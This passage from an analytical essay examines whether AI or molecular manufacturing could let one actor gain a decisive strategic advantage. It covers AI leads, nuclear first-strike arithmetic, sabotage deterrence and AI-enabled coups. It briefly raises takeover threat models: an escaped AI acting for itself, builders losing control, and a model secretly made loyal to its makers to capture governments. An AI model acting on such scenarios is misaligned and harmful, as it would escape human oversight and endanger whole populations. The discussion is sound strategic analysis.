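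Some readers thought Davidson had been too cautious. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that even a small nation could outgrow the rest if it had a large enough head start in an intelligence explosion, probably years but perhaps months. The commenter expected leaks to almost stop once AIs did all the sensitive work, because no human employee would know anything worth stealing. A secret laboratory staffed by copies of a fixed AI would also be partly protected from leaks, but it would have to protect the AI itself, which a thief could copy as a file.

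The same commenter added the condition that nobody attacks the small nation or imposes a very strong trade embargo on it. Davidson likewise focuses on the economics and, in Forethought's published summary, sets aside whether other countries would intervene militarily. That leaves out the response a country would most likely face if its growth threatened to put every other government at its mercy. A small country would be especially exposed because it would depend on imports of chips, energy and raw materials until its own industry had grown.

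Sytsma says that economic dominance does not necessarily lead to political or military dominance, and that whether it does depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice. A country a hundred times as rich as its rival can build a far larger army, but the rival may still be able to destroy its cities.

### Rivals one step behind

A leader's AI might be able to overwhelm every country as it is today and still fail against countries whose AI is almost as good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this point in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing against the view that governments should hurry to build AGI first. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Supporters of a race often seem to assume that, at some level, AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone below it, even those just one level down. If progress is fairly continuous, a decisive advantage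 may instead require something like level 30 when rivals are at level 15.

This limits what any demonstration of an AI's power can show. The hacking tests in the previous section, for example, used networks without active defenders. A rival one level behind would have AI that could find and repair many of the same weaknesses first.

The lead needed for a gap of 15 levels depends on how quickly levels arrive. If each level takes four months, the leader must be five years ahead. If progress is ten times faster, each level takes 12 days and a lead of six months is enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument therefore does not exclude a decisive advantage, but the outcome again depends on whether the lead shrinks as progress speeds up.

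There are several reasons to think that leads in AI are hard to enlarge. It may cost more to advance the frontier than to catch up with it, because returns to computing power and data diminish. If the leader sells access to its model, a follower can train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. State hackers could also steal the leading model. On a five-level scale of security, where the top level would stop the best-resourced states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. Rivals might also sabotage the leader.

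Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not treat any of this as conclusive. AI might improve the leader's security, and better algorithms could produce large leads if each generation of AI helped to find still better ones. But they doubt that even an intelligence explosion would give a government a decisive advantage, because a government moving that quickly would be more likely to lose control of its AI. That reason applies less to someone using a fixed system, who could take longer to test it.

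Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the best proprietary models by months rather than years. This suggests that developers without access to a leading company's parameters can reproduce much of what its models do fairly soon. A company that wanted a lead of several years would have to be much better at preventing rivals from catching up than the leading companies are now.

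However, a lag on benchmarks does not measure how far behind a rival would be in a conflict. An open model may match an older proprietary one on published tests and still be less reliable at long or unfamiliar tasks. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models that companies use internally, so the true lead could be longer. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run. Two countries with identical models would be very unequal if one had ten times the computing power, or if only one had connected the model to its factories and armed forces.

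The lag also depends on leading companies selling access to their models and researchers publishing much of their work. If the leaders stopped selling access and publishing, as Kokotajlo imagined, followers would have fewer model outputs to learn from and fewer papers to read. They would probably fall further behind, but the leaders would also lose income and miss any discoveries that others stopped publishing in response.

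Theft is a greater threat to a leader whose AI does not improve. A stolen copy of a quickly improving model soon becomes out of date, but a rival that steals a fixed model has the same AI as the leader from then on. The leader would keep only the advantages that the thief could not copy, such as its computers, its factories and whatever it had already built with the AI's help. A large state can accumulate these much more easily than a company or an escaped AI can, so a lasting lead from a fixed system is most plausible for an actor that was already powerful.

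## Nuclear retaliation as an obstacle to decisive advantage

Any state big enough to hold a lead in AI for years is likely to have a rival with nuclear weapons. The economy of the United States is almost 15 times as large as Russia's and almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but it struggles to get either country to do what it wants. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) attributes this largely to the two countries' nuclear arsenals. A nuclear-armed government that fears for its territory or its survival can always raise the risk of nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that such contests depend more on the "balance of nerves" than on the balance of power.

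A nuclear state's protection is its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* defines decisive strategic advantage by this capability: a state has such an advantage if it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This is a severe test because even an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of disarming each of the other eight nuclear states would have only a 66 per cent chance of disarming them all, if the chances were independent.

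### The arithmetic of a first strike

If a country has 100 warheads and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a chance of about 99.99 per cent for each one.

Missile defence makes the task easier. If the attacker's defences stopped nine out of ten surviving warheads, the chance that none got through would rise from 37 to 90 per cent. But if the other country had 1,000 warheads instead of 100, the chance would fall back to 37 per cent.

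The assumption of independence matters a great deal and is unlikely to be true. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and one submarine can carry as many as 200. All of a country's weapons may also depend on the same command network. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking every launch order for long enough to destroy the whole arsenal, and otherwise has to rely on the 99 per cent chance for each warhead, its chance of complete success is about 94 per cent. A shared weakness of this kind would help the attacker more than a large improvement in its missiles.

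Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too. Suppose warheads survive only if the defender has fooled the attacker's entire tracking system, and the chance of this is 1 per cent. The attacker still has a 99 per cent chance of destroying any given warhead, but now there is a 99 per cent chance that none survives and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 do. The chance of destroying a single warhead is therefore a poor guide to the risk of the whole attack.

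An attacker could hardly find out beforehand which of these situations it was in. It cannot test malware on a rival's actual nuclear command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war. It can build a model of the network, but the model will be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the network, which is a closely guarded secret. Even where realistic trials are possible, the attacker would need about 30,000 of them without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000.

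Better AI does not obviously remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave the example of a president who is told that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe it. The less his advisers could follow the system's reasoning, the less they could check it.

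How much certainty an attacker needs depends on how much damage it would accept. Academic theorists of deterrence mostly hold that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal is of little use, since the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of retaliation is enough. American policy has long followed a different approach, damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20.

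The odds of a successful first strike are much better if a leader would accept some retaliation. With 100 warheads and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance that more than five survive is only about one in 2,000. But if the true figure were 95 per cent, that chance would rise to 38 per cent. An attacker that slightly overestimated its technology could therefore believe a very risky strike was safe.

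### The claim that AI could defeat deterrence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. He expected better sensors and targeting to improve missile defence, and thought robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. He also expected superhuman hacking and billions of drones. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects the relevant passages.

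*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military superiority that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its opponents in most conflicts, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise those deterrents and do as it liked with its rivals. An AI cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure would bring only subnuclear dominance, which falls short of complete world domination.

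A state seeking a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival has three ways to prevent retaliation. It can destroy the rival's arsenal before the rival uses it, disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. It could combine all three, so none would have to work perfectly.

Submarines are generally the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are vast and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals that human analysts would miss, drawing on sonar, magnetic detectors, satellites and underwater drones. But a navy would have to build and maintain an enormous number of sensors, some of them in waters its rivals patrol. Those rivals could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, or keep their submarines close to home under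 protection. Winter-Levy cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

That forecast depends on the pace of progress. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, sensing technology would be about fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. They offer this as a thought experiment and give no reason to expect a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing. Sensors need sea trials, so this might well be one of the slower fields.

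Mobile launchers, the lorries that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, look more exposed. Armies already use AI to sort through satellite images and intercepted signals, which Winter-Levy calls a proven application. But defenders have inexpensive countermeasures that don't require good AI. They can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, transmit less and drive faster. A launcher that doubles its speed could be anywhere in an area up to four times as large by the time a missile arrives.

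Missile defence has to track objects moving at around 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within half an hour. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's. Even perfect missile defence would not stop a weapon smuggled into a port.

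**Command networks** are the least certain case because little about them is public. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that a state can also thoroughly disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and judges that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads working. The hacking tests on current AI models involved no human defenders, so they are weak evidence of how an attack on these networks would go.

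Destroying the command network might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. These arrangements are meant to let the deterrent survive the loss of the network, since dependence on the network is the shared weakness an attacker would most like to exploit.

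### Cheaper weapons

Much of this scepticism rests on cost. Sensors, satellites and interceptors already exist in some form, but nobody can afford enough of them. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could remove this barrier by the mid-2030s without any progress in robotics. He expects that AI able to do most of the intellectual work could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold.

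His argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side relying on missile defence loses. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, the defence would win.

The example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would bring it to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the rival could still add decoys that cost much less than either.

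The tenfold figure is optimistic. Pimpale examines the accounts of two rocket launch companies and finds that research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to remove at least two-thirds of production costs. Pimpale gives some reason to think it could remove part of them. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because much of the price covers design and testing.

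Pimpale's argument also depends on the rival's costs staying high, because the cost ratio would not change if both sides' costs fell tenfold. A rival a few months behind in AI would soon have cheap missiles too, so the ratio would turn against the rival only if it stayed far behind for the years it takes to build a satellite network or a missile shield. This is why Pimpale's title refers to a capabilities gap.

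### Whether any of this needs superintelligence

Most of these capabilities do not seem to need an AI that is better than people at everything. Narrow systems can search images for launchers and pick out faint signals in sonar recordings. Designing cheaper satellites and interceptors takes broad engineering skill, but many copies of a fixed system as skilled as a good human engineer might supply it. General-purpose models already find weaknesses in software.

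The trend also predates modern AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their nuclear weapons, and concluded that deterrence was "neither automatic nor permanent". An abstract of the same work attributes this to more accurate weapons and better remote sensing, both products of the computer revolution. Drawing on Lieber and Press, Pimpale adds that accurate missiles can carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that an attack on an arsenal might then kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order it.

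Superintelligence might be necessary to overcome a nuclear deterrent before rivals can adapt. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. Over the past 80 years, states have mostly adapted in time. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes the same observation about the early Cold War, and argues that recursive self-improvement could let the leader jump years or even centuries ahead before its rivals respond. Without such a jump, a rival that notices its submarines becoming easier to find has time to build decoys, quieter boats or more missiles.

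But states do not always adapt quickly. According to research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that Winter-Levy summarises, the American navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s than most people realise. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to change how it built and used them. The American advantage lasted for years and did not require an intelligence explosion. Even so, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one attack.

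Deception could also improve along with detection. Lalwani cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that militaries could use AI to plan deceptions that offset whatever their opponents gain in awareness. According to Winter-Levy, Geist also thinks that some of the problems an attacker would have to solve may be computationally intractable, even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy was not sure he would make so strong a claim himself. If those problems are intractable, even superintelligence would not be sufficient for a disarming strike.

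Unlike the larger schemes, adding a narrow AI to existing intelligence work may go unnoticed. A rival can see a new fleet of satellites or an ocean filling up with sensors, but it cannot see a better program analysing data that the state already collects. However, such a secret is hard to use for anything except an attack. If the state threatened its rival by revealing that it could find every launcher, the rival would move and hide them differently. Without attacking, the state could therefore use the program to learn about its rival but not to dominate it.

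### Why rivals might act first

A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong reason to intervene while it still has one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses this to argue against racing to build superintelligence. Those who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. If both assumptions are true, America's rivals will see its project as a threat to their existence. They might launch limited strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping that any resulting war would also stay limited.

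A racing state could escape this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. The assumption that states are well informed rules out the first case, and Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size would probably be impossible to hide. Rivals who expect to win will not attack, but then the leader's victory is far from certain.

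They add two dangers for a state that gets past the first. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if the builders lost control. If the builders kept control, they would gain so much power at home that democratic checks would probably not survive.

Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, with invented values, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, racing together 2, and holding back while the other races 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Inspections that raise each side's confidence above that level could prevent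 the race without changing what either side wants.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether AGI will break the deterrence that has kept the superpowers from war for 70 years. Neither answer gives a state much reason to race to build AGI. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, and if it fails, everyone will be less safe.

Katzke and Futerman argue that AI gives a state a decisive military advantage only if it causes an extremely rapid leap in military capability and also undermines nuclear deterrence. This makes it harder to argue that AI could give a decisive advantage without improving itself. If military capability improved gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep up, or interfere before the improvement was complete. They accept that gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage if one state advanced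 unimpeded, but they consider this unlikely.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage could create stability. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, whether by secretly degrading a training run or, at the extreme, by bombing a data centre. Because every state expects this, none tries. They believe the major AI powers are already in this position, since AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend making data centres more transparent, building them away from cities, and communicating clearly about how each side would escalate.

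The motive has some precedent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, which suggests that states may hesitate even when the threat is nuclear.

### Sabotage without an explosion to stop

The standard example of a project worth sabotaging is one about to set off an intelligence explosion. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine that Beijing has overtaken American laboratories and is close to building AI that recursively improves itself. Such a project has a recognisable point of no return, and stopping it beforehand prevents most of the harm. When a project instead adds a little to a state's military power each year, there is no such point, and rivals would have to decide when an advance as small as a slightly better tracking program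 justified a war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives a related reason to doubt that the arrangement is stable. It lasts only while states can monitor and sabotage one another's AI projects. They probably can today, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. The projects' security must also be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign governments.

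A narrow military AI is a poor target for sabotage or attack. It may need far less computing power than a leading general-purpose model, which would make it easier to hide. Once it is trained, it is too late to sabotage the training, and its developers can keep copies in several places. Destroying a data centre would reduce the number of copies they could run, but they could still run copies elsewhere. Pimpale similarly argues that intervention against powerful AI in general works only if it comes early.

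Slow progress makes an AI project harder to stop by sabotage but easier to counter by ordinary military means. To threaten a nuclear state, a fixed AI would need things such as satellites, ocean sensors and interceptors, which are large, visible and slow to build. A rival could sabotage these instead of the AI project, or bargain over them. Pimpale thinks a treaty limiting satellite networks and interceptors has precedents, but doubts the leading state would have any reason to sign. The rival could also build more missiles, which is much less provocative than bombing a data centre.

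Those countermeasures protect the deterrent but raise the risk of an accident. A frightened state may drive its launchers faster, shorten the time it takes to decide on a launch, or allow junior officers to fire without orders. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are particularly worried about states with fewer resources and less experience of handling nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan. A state that pursues a decisive advantage could therefore cause a nuclear war even if it never gets that advantage.

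### Avoiding the deterrent

Nuclear weapons protect a state only against threats that its leaders would risk nuclear war to stop. A rival could instead try to get what it wanted through sanctions, propaganda or cyberattacks, or could outgrow everyone else economically. Winter-Levy concedes that AI might create new methods of this kind, but he describes the record of such methods against nuclear states as extremely mixed, "to put it very generously". They tend to fail on the issues a government cares about most, which would certainly include avoiding its own subjugation.

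Retaliation also requires a target that the attacker values. An AI acting for itself has no cities or population, so the threat that restrains governments might do little to deter it. It would still need electricity and working computers, as Sotala pointed out, and a nuclear war could destroy both. But the defender would have to know that an AI was behind the attack, and might have to bomb its own territory or a neutral country to reach the AI.

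The most promising way around the deterrent is to take over a nuclear state from within, because no government can aim nuclear missiles at conspirators in its own capital. The usual safeguard against a coup is that its leaders need thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers to obey them, enough of whom may refuse. AI systems that could do the same work would weaken this safeguard if they obeyed only the conspirators. They would only need to replace the people whose refusal would otherwise stop the coup, which would not require superintelligence or self-improvement.

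Current AI systems cannot replace an army, and conspirators would have to get their AI into police and military organisations that vet their purchases. This would be much easier for an official with lawful authority over those organisations than for a company or an outsider. Katzke and Futerman warn that winning an AI race could make the danger worse, and Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the winning state could remain internally stable.

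A successful coup would give a small group everything the state possessed, but it would not remove the state's enemies. Conspirators who seized Washington would still face the Russian and Chinese nuclear arsenals. Seizing a state would therefore confer a decisive strategic advantage only if that state already had one or could then acquire it. A company or faction would still gain enormously, because instead of having to defeat every government, it could capture one and then compete as a great power.

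Conspirators could get further by capturing several nuclear states. If many governments used copies of the same AI model, and its makers had secretly made it loyal to themselves, the makers might capture those governments together. But nuclear rivals are the least likely to trust one another's AI with their armed forces, so this danger seems greater among allies.

A coup could also change how much damage the state's rulers would accept. Winter-Levy says that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its leaders held back from attacking the Soviet Union partly because they thought the public would not tolerate it. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were mostly machines would have less to fear from public opinion. The coup would not improve the 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100 warheads in the arsenal described earlier, but a ruler prepared to lose five cities might consider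 the same attacking weapons good enough.

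## Molecular manufacturing and other physical technologies

Pimpale expects AI to make the hardware for defeating a nuclear deterrent affordable. A technology that made production extremely cheap could do the same without AI. Molecular manufacturing has been the main candidate since the 1980s, and it is the standard example of Dewey's "other decisive technological advantage".

### What Drexler proposed

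Drexler, who later wrote about AI services, described molecular manufacturing in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The central device is the assembler, a machine that would hold reactive molecules exactly where they need to be to bond. According to the summary of the book in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), assemblers would be able to build anything with absolute precision and would let people colonise the solar system. They could also build more assemblers.

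In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle quote Drexler's estimate of how quickly a molecular assembler could copy itself. He calculated that a simple assembler with its own computer would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes. Working alone, it would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be almost 69 billion assemblers by then.

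Drexler concluded from this that a state with assemblers could build a decisive military force very quickly. He called whoever first developed assemblers the "leading force" and expected a government or group of governments to control it. He hoped that democracies would develop them first and use their lead to build defences. *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of his later co-written book *Unbounding the Future*, describes an imagined race for the technology between Japan, Europe and the United States. In this scenario, military strategists on all sides study what it would allow a technologically superior power to do, and are shaken by what they find. By 2003 Drexler was arguing that, in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

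### How doubling turns a design lead into a material one

A state that knows how to make a better aircraft still needs time to build the factories and train the workers. A factory that can copy itself removes most of that delay. Thirty doublings turn 1 kilogram of machinery into about a million tonnes, which takes a month at one doubling a day and 30 years at one doubling a year.

If two sides start with the same amount of machinery and double it equally fast, the leader's stock is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time) times its rival's. The table shows this ratio for a one-month lead while both are still growing.

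| Doubling time | Time from 1 kg to a million tonnes | Leader's stock compared with a rival one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 month | about a billion times as large |
| 1 week | 7 months | about 20 times |
| 1 month | 2.5 years | 2 times |
| 1 year | 30 years | 1.06 times |

The argument depends almost entirely on the doubling time. A 30-day head start gives the leader about a million tonnes of machinery when its rival has one kilogram if the machinery doubles daily, but only about 6 per cent more than its rival if it doubles annually.

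Freitas and Merkle estimate in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that a modern industrial park or machine shop needs from months to a year to produce its own equivalent. A millionfold expansion takes 20 doublings, or about 2 to 20 years at that rate, and they doubt that anyone would pay to wait that long for a factory that might be obsolete when finished. For machines that copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, they estimate about two and a half days. Twenty cycles of 1,000 seconds actually take less than six hours, but either time would be short enough to surprise a rival.

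A million tonnes is only about five hours of world steel production. The leader would need another 11 doublings to match a year's output by weight, although its products might be worth far more per tonne. Growth also stops when energy or land runs out. A rival one month behind would then catch up a month later, unless the leader had already used its advantage or seized the resources its rival needed.

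Theft is a further danger, as it is for the owner of a fixed AI. A spy who steals a missile drawing still needs an industry to build the missile, whereas a stolen kilogram of self-copying machinery can grow to a million tonnes in 30 doublings.

### Whether a leading force would get far enough ahead

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, thought it unlikely that any nation would ever gain a decisive lead through molecular manufacturing. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he pointed out that the research was already international and that the industry would probably grow up in several countries at once. He also expected the cost of developing assemblers to fall steeply, so a country could spend enormous sums to get them first and still be only a few years ahead of countries that could not afford a Manhattan Project.

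If machinery doubled every day, a few years would be ample, which leaves only Gubrud's doubt about what the leader could do with the time. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until molecular machines were very refined, and he questioned whether politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal even then. He thought democratic leaders would probably refuse to start an unprovoked war even against a large country that had lost its nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the potential targets would be hurrying to catch up.

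The point about nerve concerns the willingness to use an advantage, which Bostrom distinguished from having one. The point about refinement is harder to answer. A self-copying factory can make only what its owners know how to design, and making a million copies of a missile shield that has never faced a real attack does not make it any more certain that the design works.

Gubrud was more worried about roughly equal rivals. Each could multiply its arsenal cheaply and quickly, so each would feel pressure to begin before the other did. Where their forces met at sea or in space, the first to strike would have the advantage. He also expected a wide gap between states that had the technology and those that did not. Drexler's leading force might therefore dominate most countries but still face two or three it could not safely attack.

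### Energy, raw materials and "grey goo"

Very fast doubling soon runs into energy limits. Suppose making a kilogram of new machinery takes 100 megajoules, which is between the energy needed for a kilogram of steel and a kilogram of aluminium today. At one doubling a day, the doubling that brought the total to a million tonnes would draw about 600 gigawatts, more than the average electricity output of the United States. Three days later, making the new machinery would take more electricity than the world generates.

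The machinery could build its own solar collectors, but sunlight would supply energy slowly. A square metre of collector that averages 40 watts gathers about 3.5 megajoules a day. If it weighs a kilogram, it needs about a month to gather the energy to build another. Thirty doublings would then take almost two and a half years, and the collectors would cover 1,000 square kilometres. Collectors a tenth as heavy would double in three days, but the same mass would cover 10,000 square kilometres, and rivals could find them by satellite and attack them with missiles.

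These figures are illustrative, and a process that needed less energy would improve them. But a machine that can copy itself in 1,000 seconds in a bottle of chemicals does not give its owner an industry that doubles that fast. Raw materials seem to be a smaller obstacle. Gubrud thought most nations had enough natural resources to support an arsenal many times larger than any in history.

Drexler had also warned of machines that would live off the natural environment. Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* quotes Drexler as writing that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This scenario became known as grey goo. It would endanger everyone, including whoever made the machines, so it has little to do with strategic advantage.

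Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarised *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix. The paper argues that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. Drexler came to regret how much attention the fear of runaway machines received, and complained that it had distracted people from serious issues, including strategic competition.

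Manufacturing capacity could still double repeatedly without free-living replicators, as the word "exponential" in the paper's title suggests. In his exchange with Smalley, Drexler described desktop factories, with computers and conveyors inside, that could build many products, including more such factories. Their owner would have to supply power, prepared chemicals and instructions. That makes an accident less likely and gives the owner control over what the factories do, which a conqueror needs. It also gives an enemy supply lines to attack.

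### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading advocate of other kinds of nanotechnology, did not think assemblers were physically possible. In 2001 he argued that a machine placing single atoms would need "fingers" to control all the other atoms around the reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler replied that none of his designs had fingers. He said a machine would only have to bring a reactive molecule to the right position, since the atoms within it stay bonded to their neighbours.

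Smalley then asked what would do the work instead. He accepted that enzymes carry out precise chemistry, but argued that they work only in water and that life's water-based chemistry cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would keep reactive molecules apart until they were supposed to meet, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

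Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would get a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design that nobody had proposed. But the length of the list was a fair question, and they could not settle it in an exchange of letters.

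*A Matter of Size* (2006), a National Research Council committee's review of American nanotechnology research, took a middle position. The committee found no fundamental physical barrier to patterning material at the scale of atoms. It calculated that industry would reach that scale in about 40 years, in the mid-2040s, if the smallest features in industrial production kept halving every five years. To make large objects, Drexler's factories would also have to combine very high speed with very few errors and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that the attainable speeds, error rates and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time".

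The committee accepted that Drexler's calculations used established science. It objected that the machines could be built only with tools that did not exist, and that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets and to studies of space elevators. The comparison is fair to both sides, since a rocket reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper and nobody has built a space elevator.

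The committee asked for experiments to test the key ideas. Drexler had co-founded the Foresight Institute, whose *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented this as fairly good news. It suggested that some advocates might have wanted more, but rated the review well above earlier ones from Washington.

### Where the experiments stand

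Twenty years later, some of those experiments have been done. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report building small carbon structures by mechanical positioning. Cowie and Deimert work at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, and their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle.

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip across a surface. The researchers reverse this arrangement, using tall molecules standing on a surface as the tips and building on a flat silicon chip above them. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms. The researchers first strip hydrogen from two chosen silicon atoms on the chip so that those atoms can bond. They then bring the chip and a molecule together in steps of 50 picometres, less than half the length of the carbon pair, until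 carbon bonds to silicon. When they pull the chip and molecule apart, the carbon pair breaks away from the molecule and stays on the chip. They turn the voltage off for this stage, so movement alone drives the reaction.

In this way Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of atoms in the shape of an X. They also added second pairs to existing ones to make chains of four carbon atoms. Each step gave the intended result in between 84 per cent (27 of 32) and 97 per cent (71 of 73) of attempts. Multiplying the success rates for the four steps that produce two neighbouring chains gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing all four without a mistake.

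This is evidence against Smalley's broadest claim. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, with no enzyme and no water, pushing two objects together mostly produced the reaction the researchers wanted. However, this worked only after they prepared the site, because the same kind of transfer gives a wide range of products on bare silicon. Few reactions are reliable so far. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) adds to them, with molecular tools that remove silicon atoms and others that deposit carbon. The paper presents these methods as a prerequisite for eventual atomically precise products, a modest claim that seems about right.

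Experiments are still very far from producing an assembler. Drexler's simple machine has up to 150 million atoms. Placing them two at a time takes 75 million steps, and to have an even chance of finishing without an error, the failure rate would have to be below about one step in 100 million. In Cowie and colleagues' experiments, 3 to 16 steps in every 100 failed. The true requirement may be much looser, because designers could tolerate some errors, or build small parts and throw away the bad ones.

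Speed is as big a problem. The researchers take an image after every 50-picometre step. Even if they could place a pair of atoms every second, they would need more than two years to build a machine of 150 million atoms. Nothing they have built so far helps them build the next thing, either. Each molecular tool delivers one pair of atoms, and its replacement has to come from ordinary chemistry.

Going from 18 atoms to 150 million takes 23 doublings. If the largest structure doubled in size every year, researchers would reach 150 million atoms in 2049. If it doubled every four months, they would reach it in 2034. Both rates are hypothetical, and the atom count alone makes the technology look closer than it is, because an assembler also has to move and follow instructions.

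### Code-breaking and pathogens

Turchin suggested that a quantum computer able to break current encryption might give one side supremacy in code-breaking, and that this could be enough to win a third world war because it would expose the other side's secrets. That side could also learn something about the size of its lead. Turchin noted that the Allied codebreakers could infer that Germany had nothing comparable, because Germany would otherwise have adopted harder codes.

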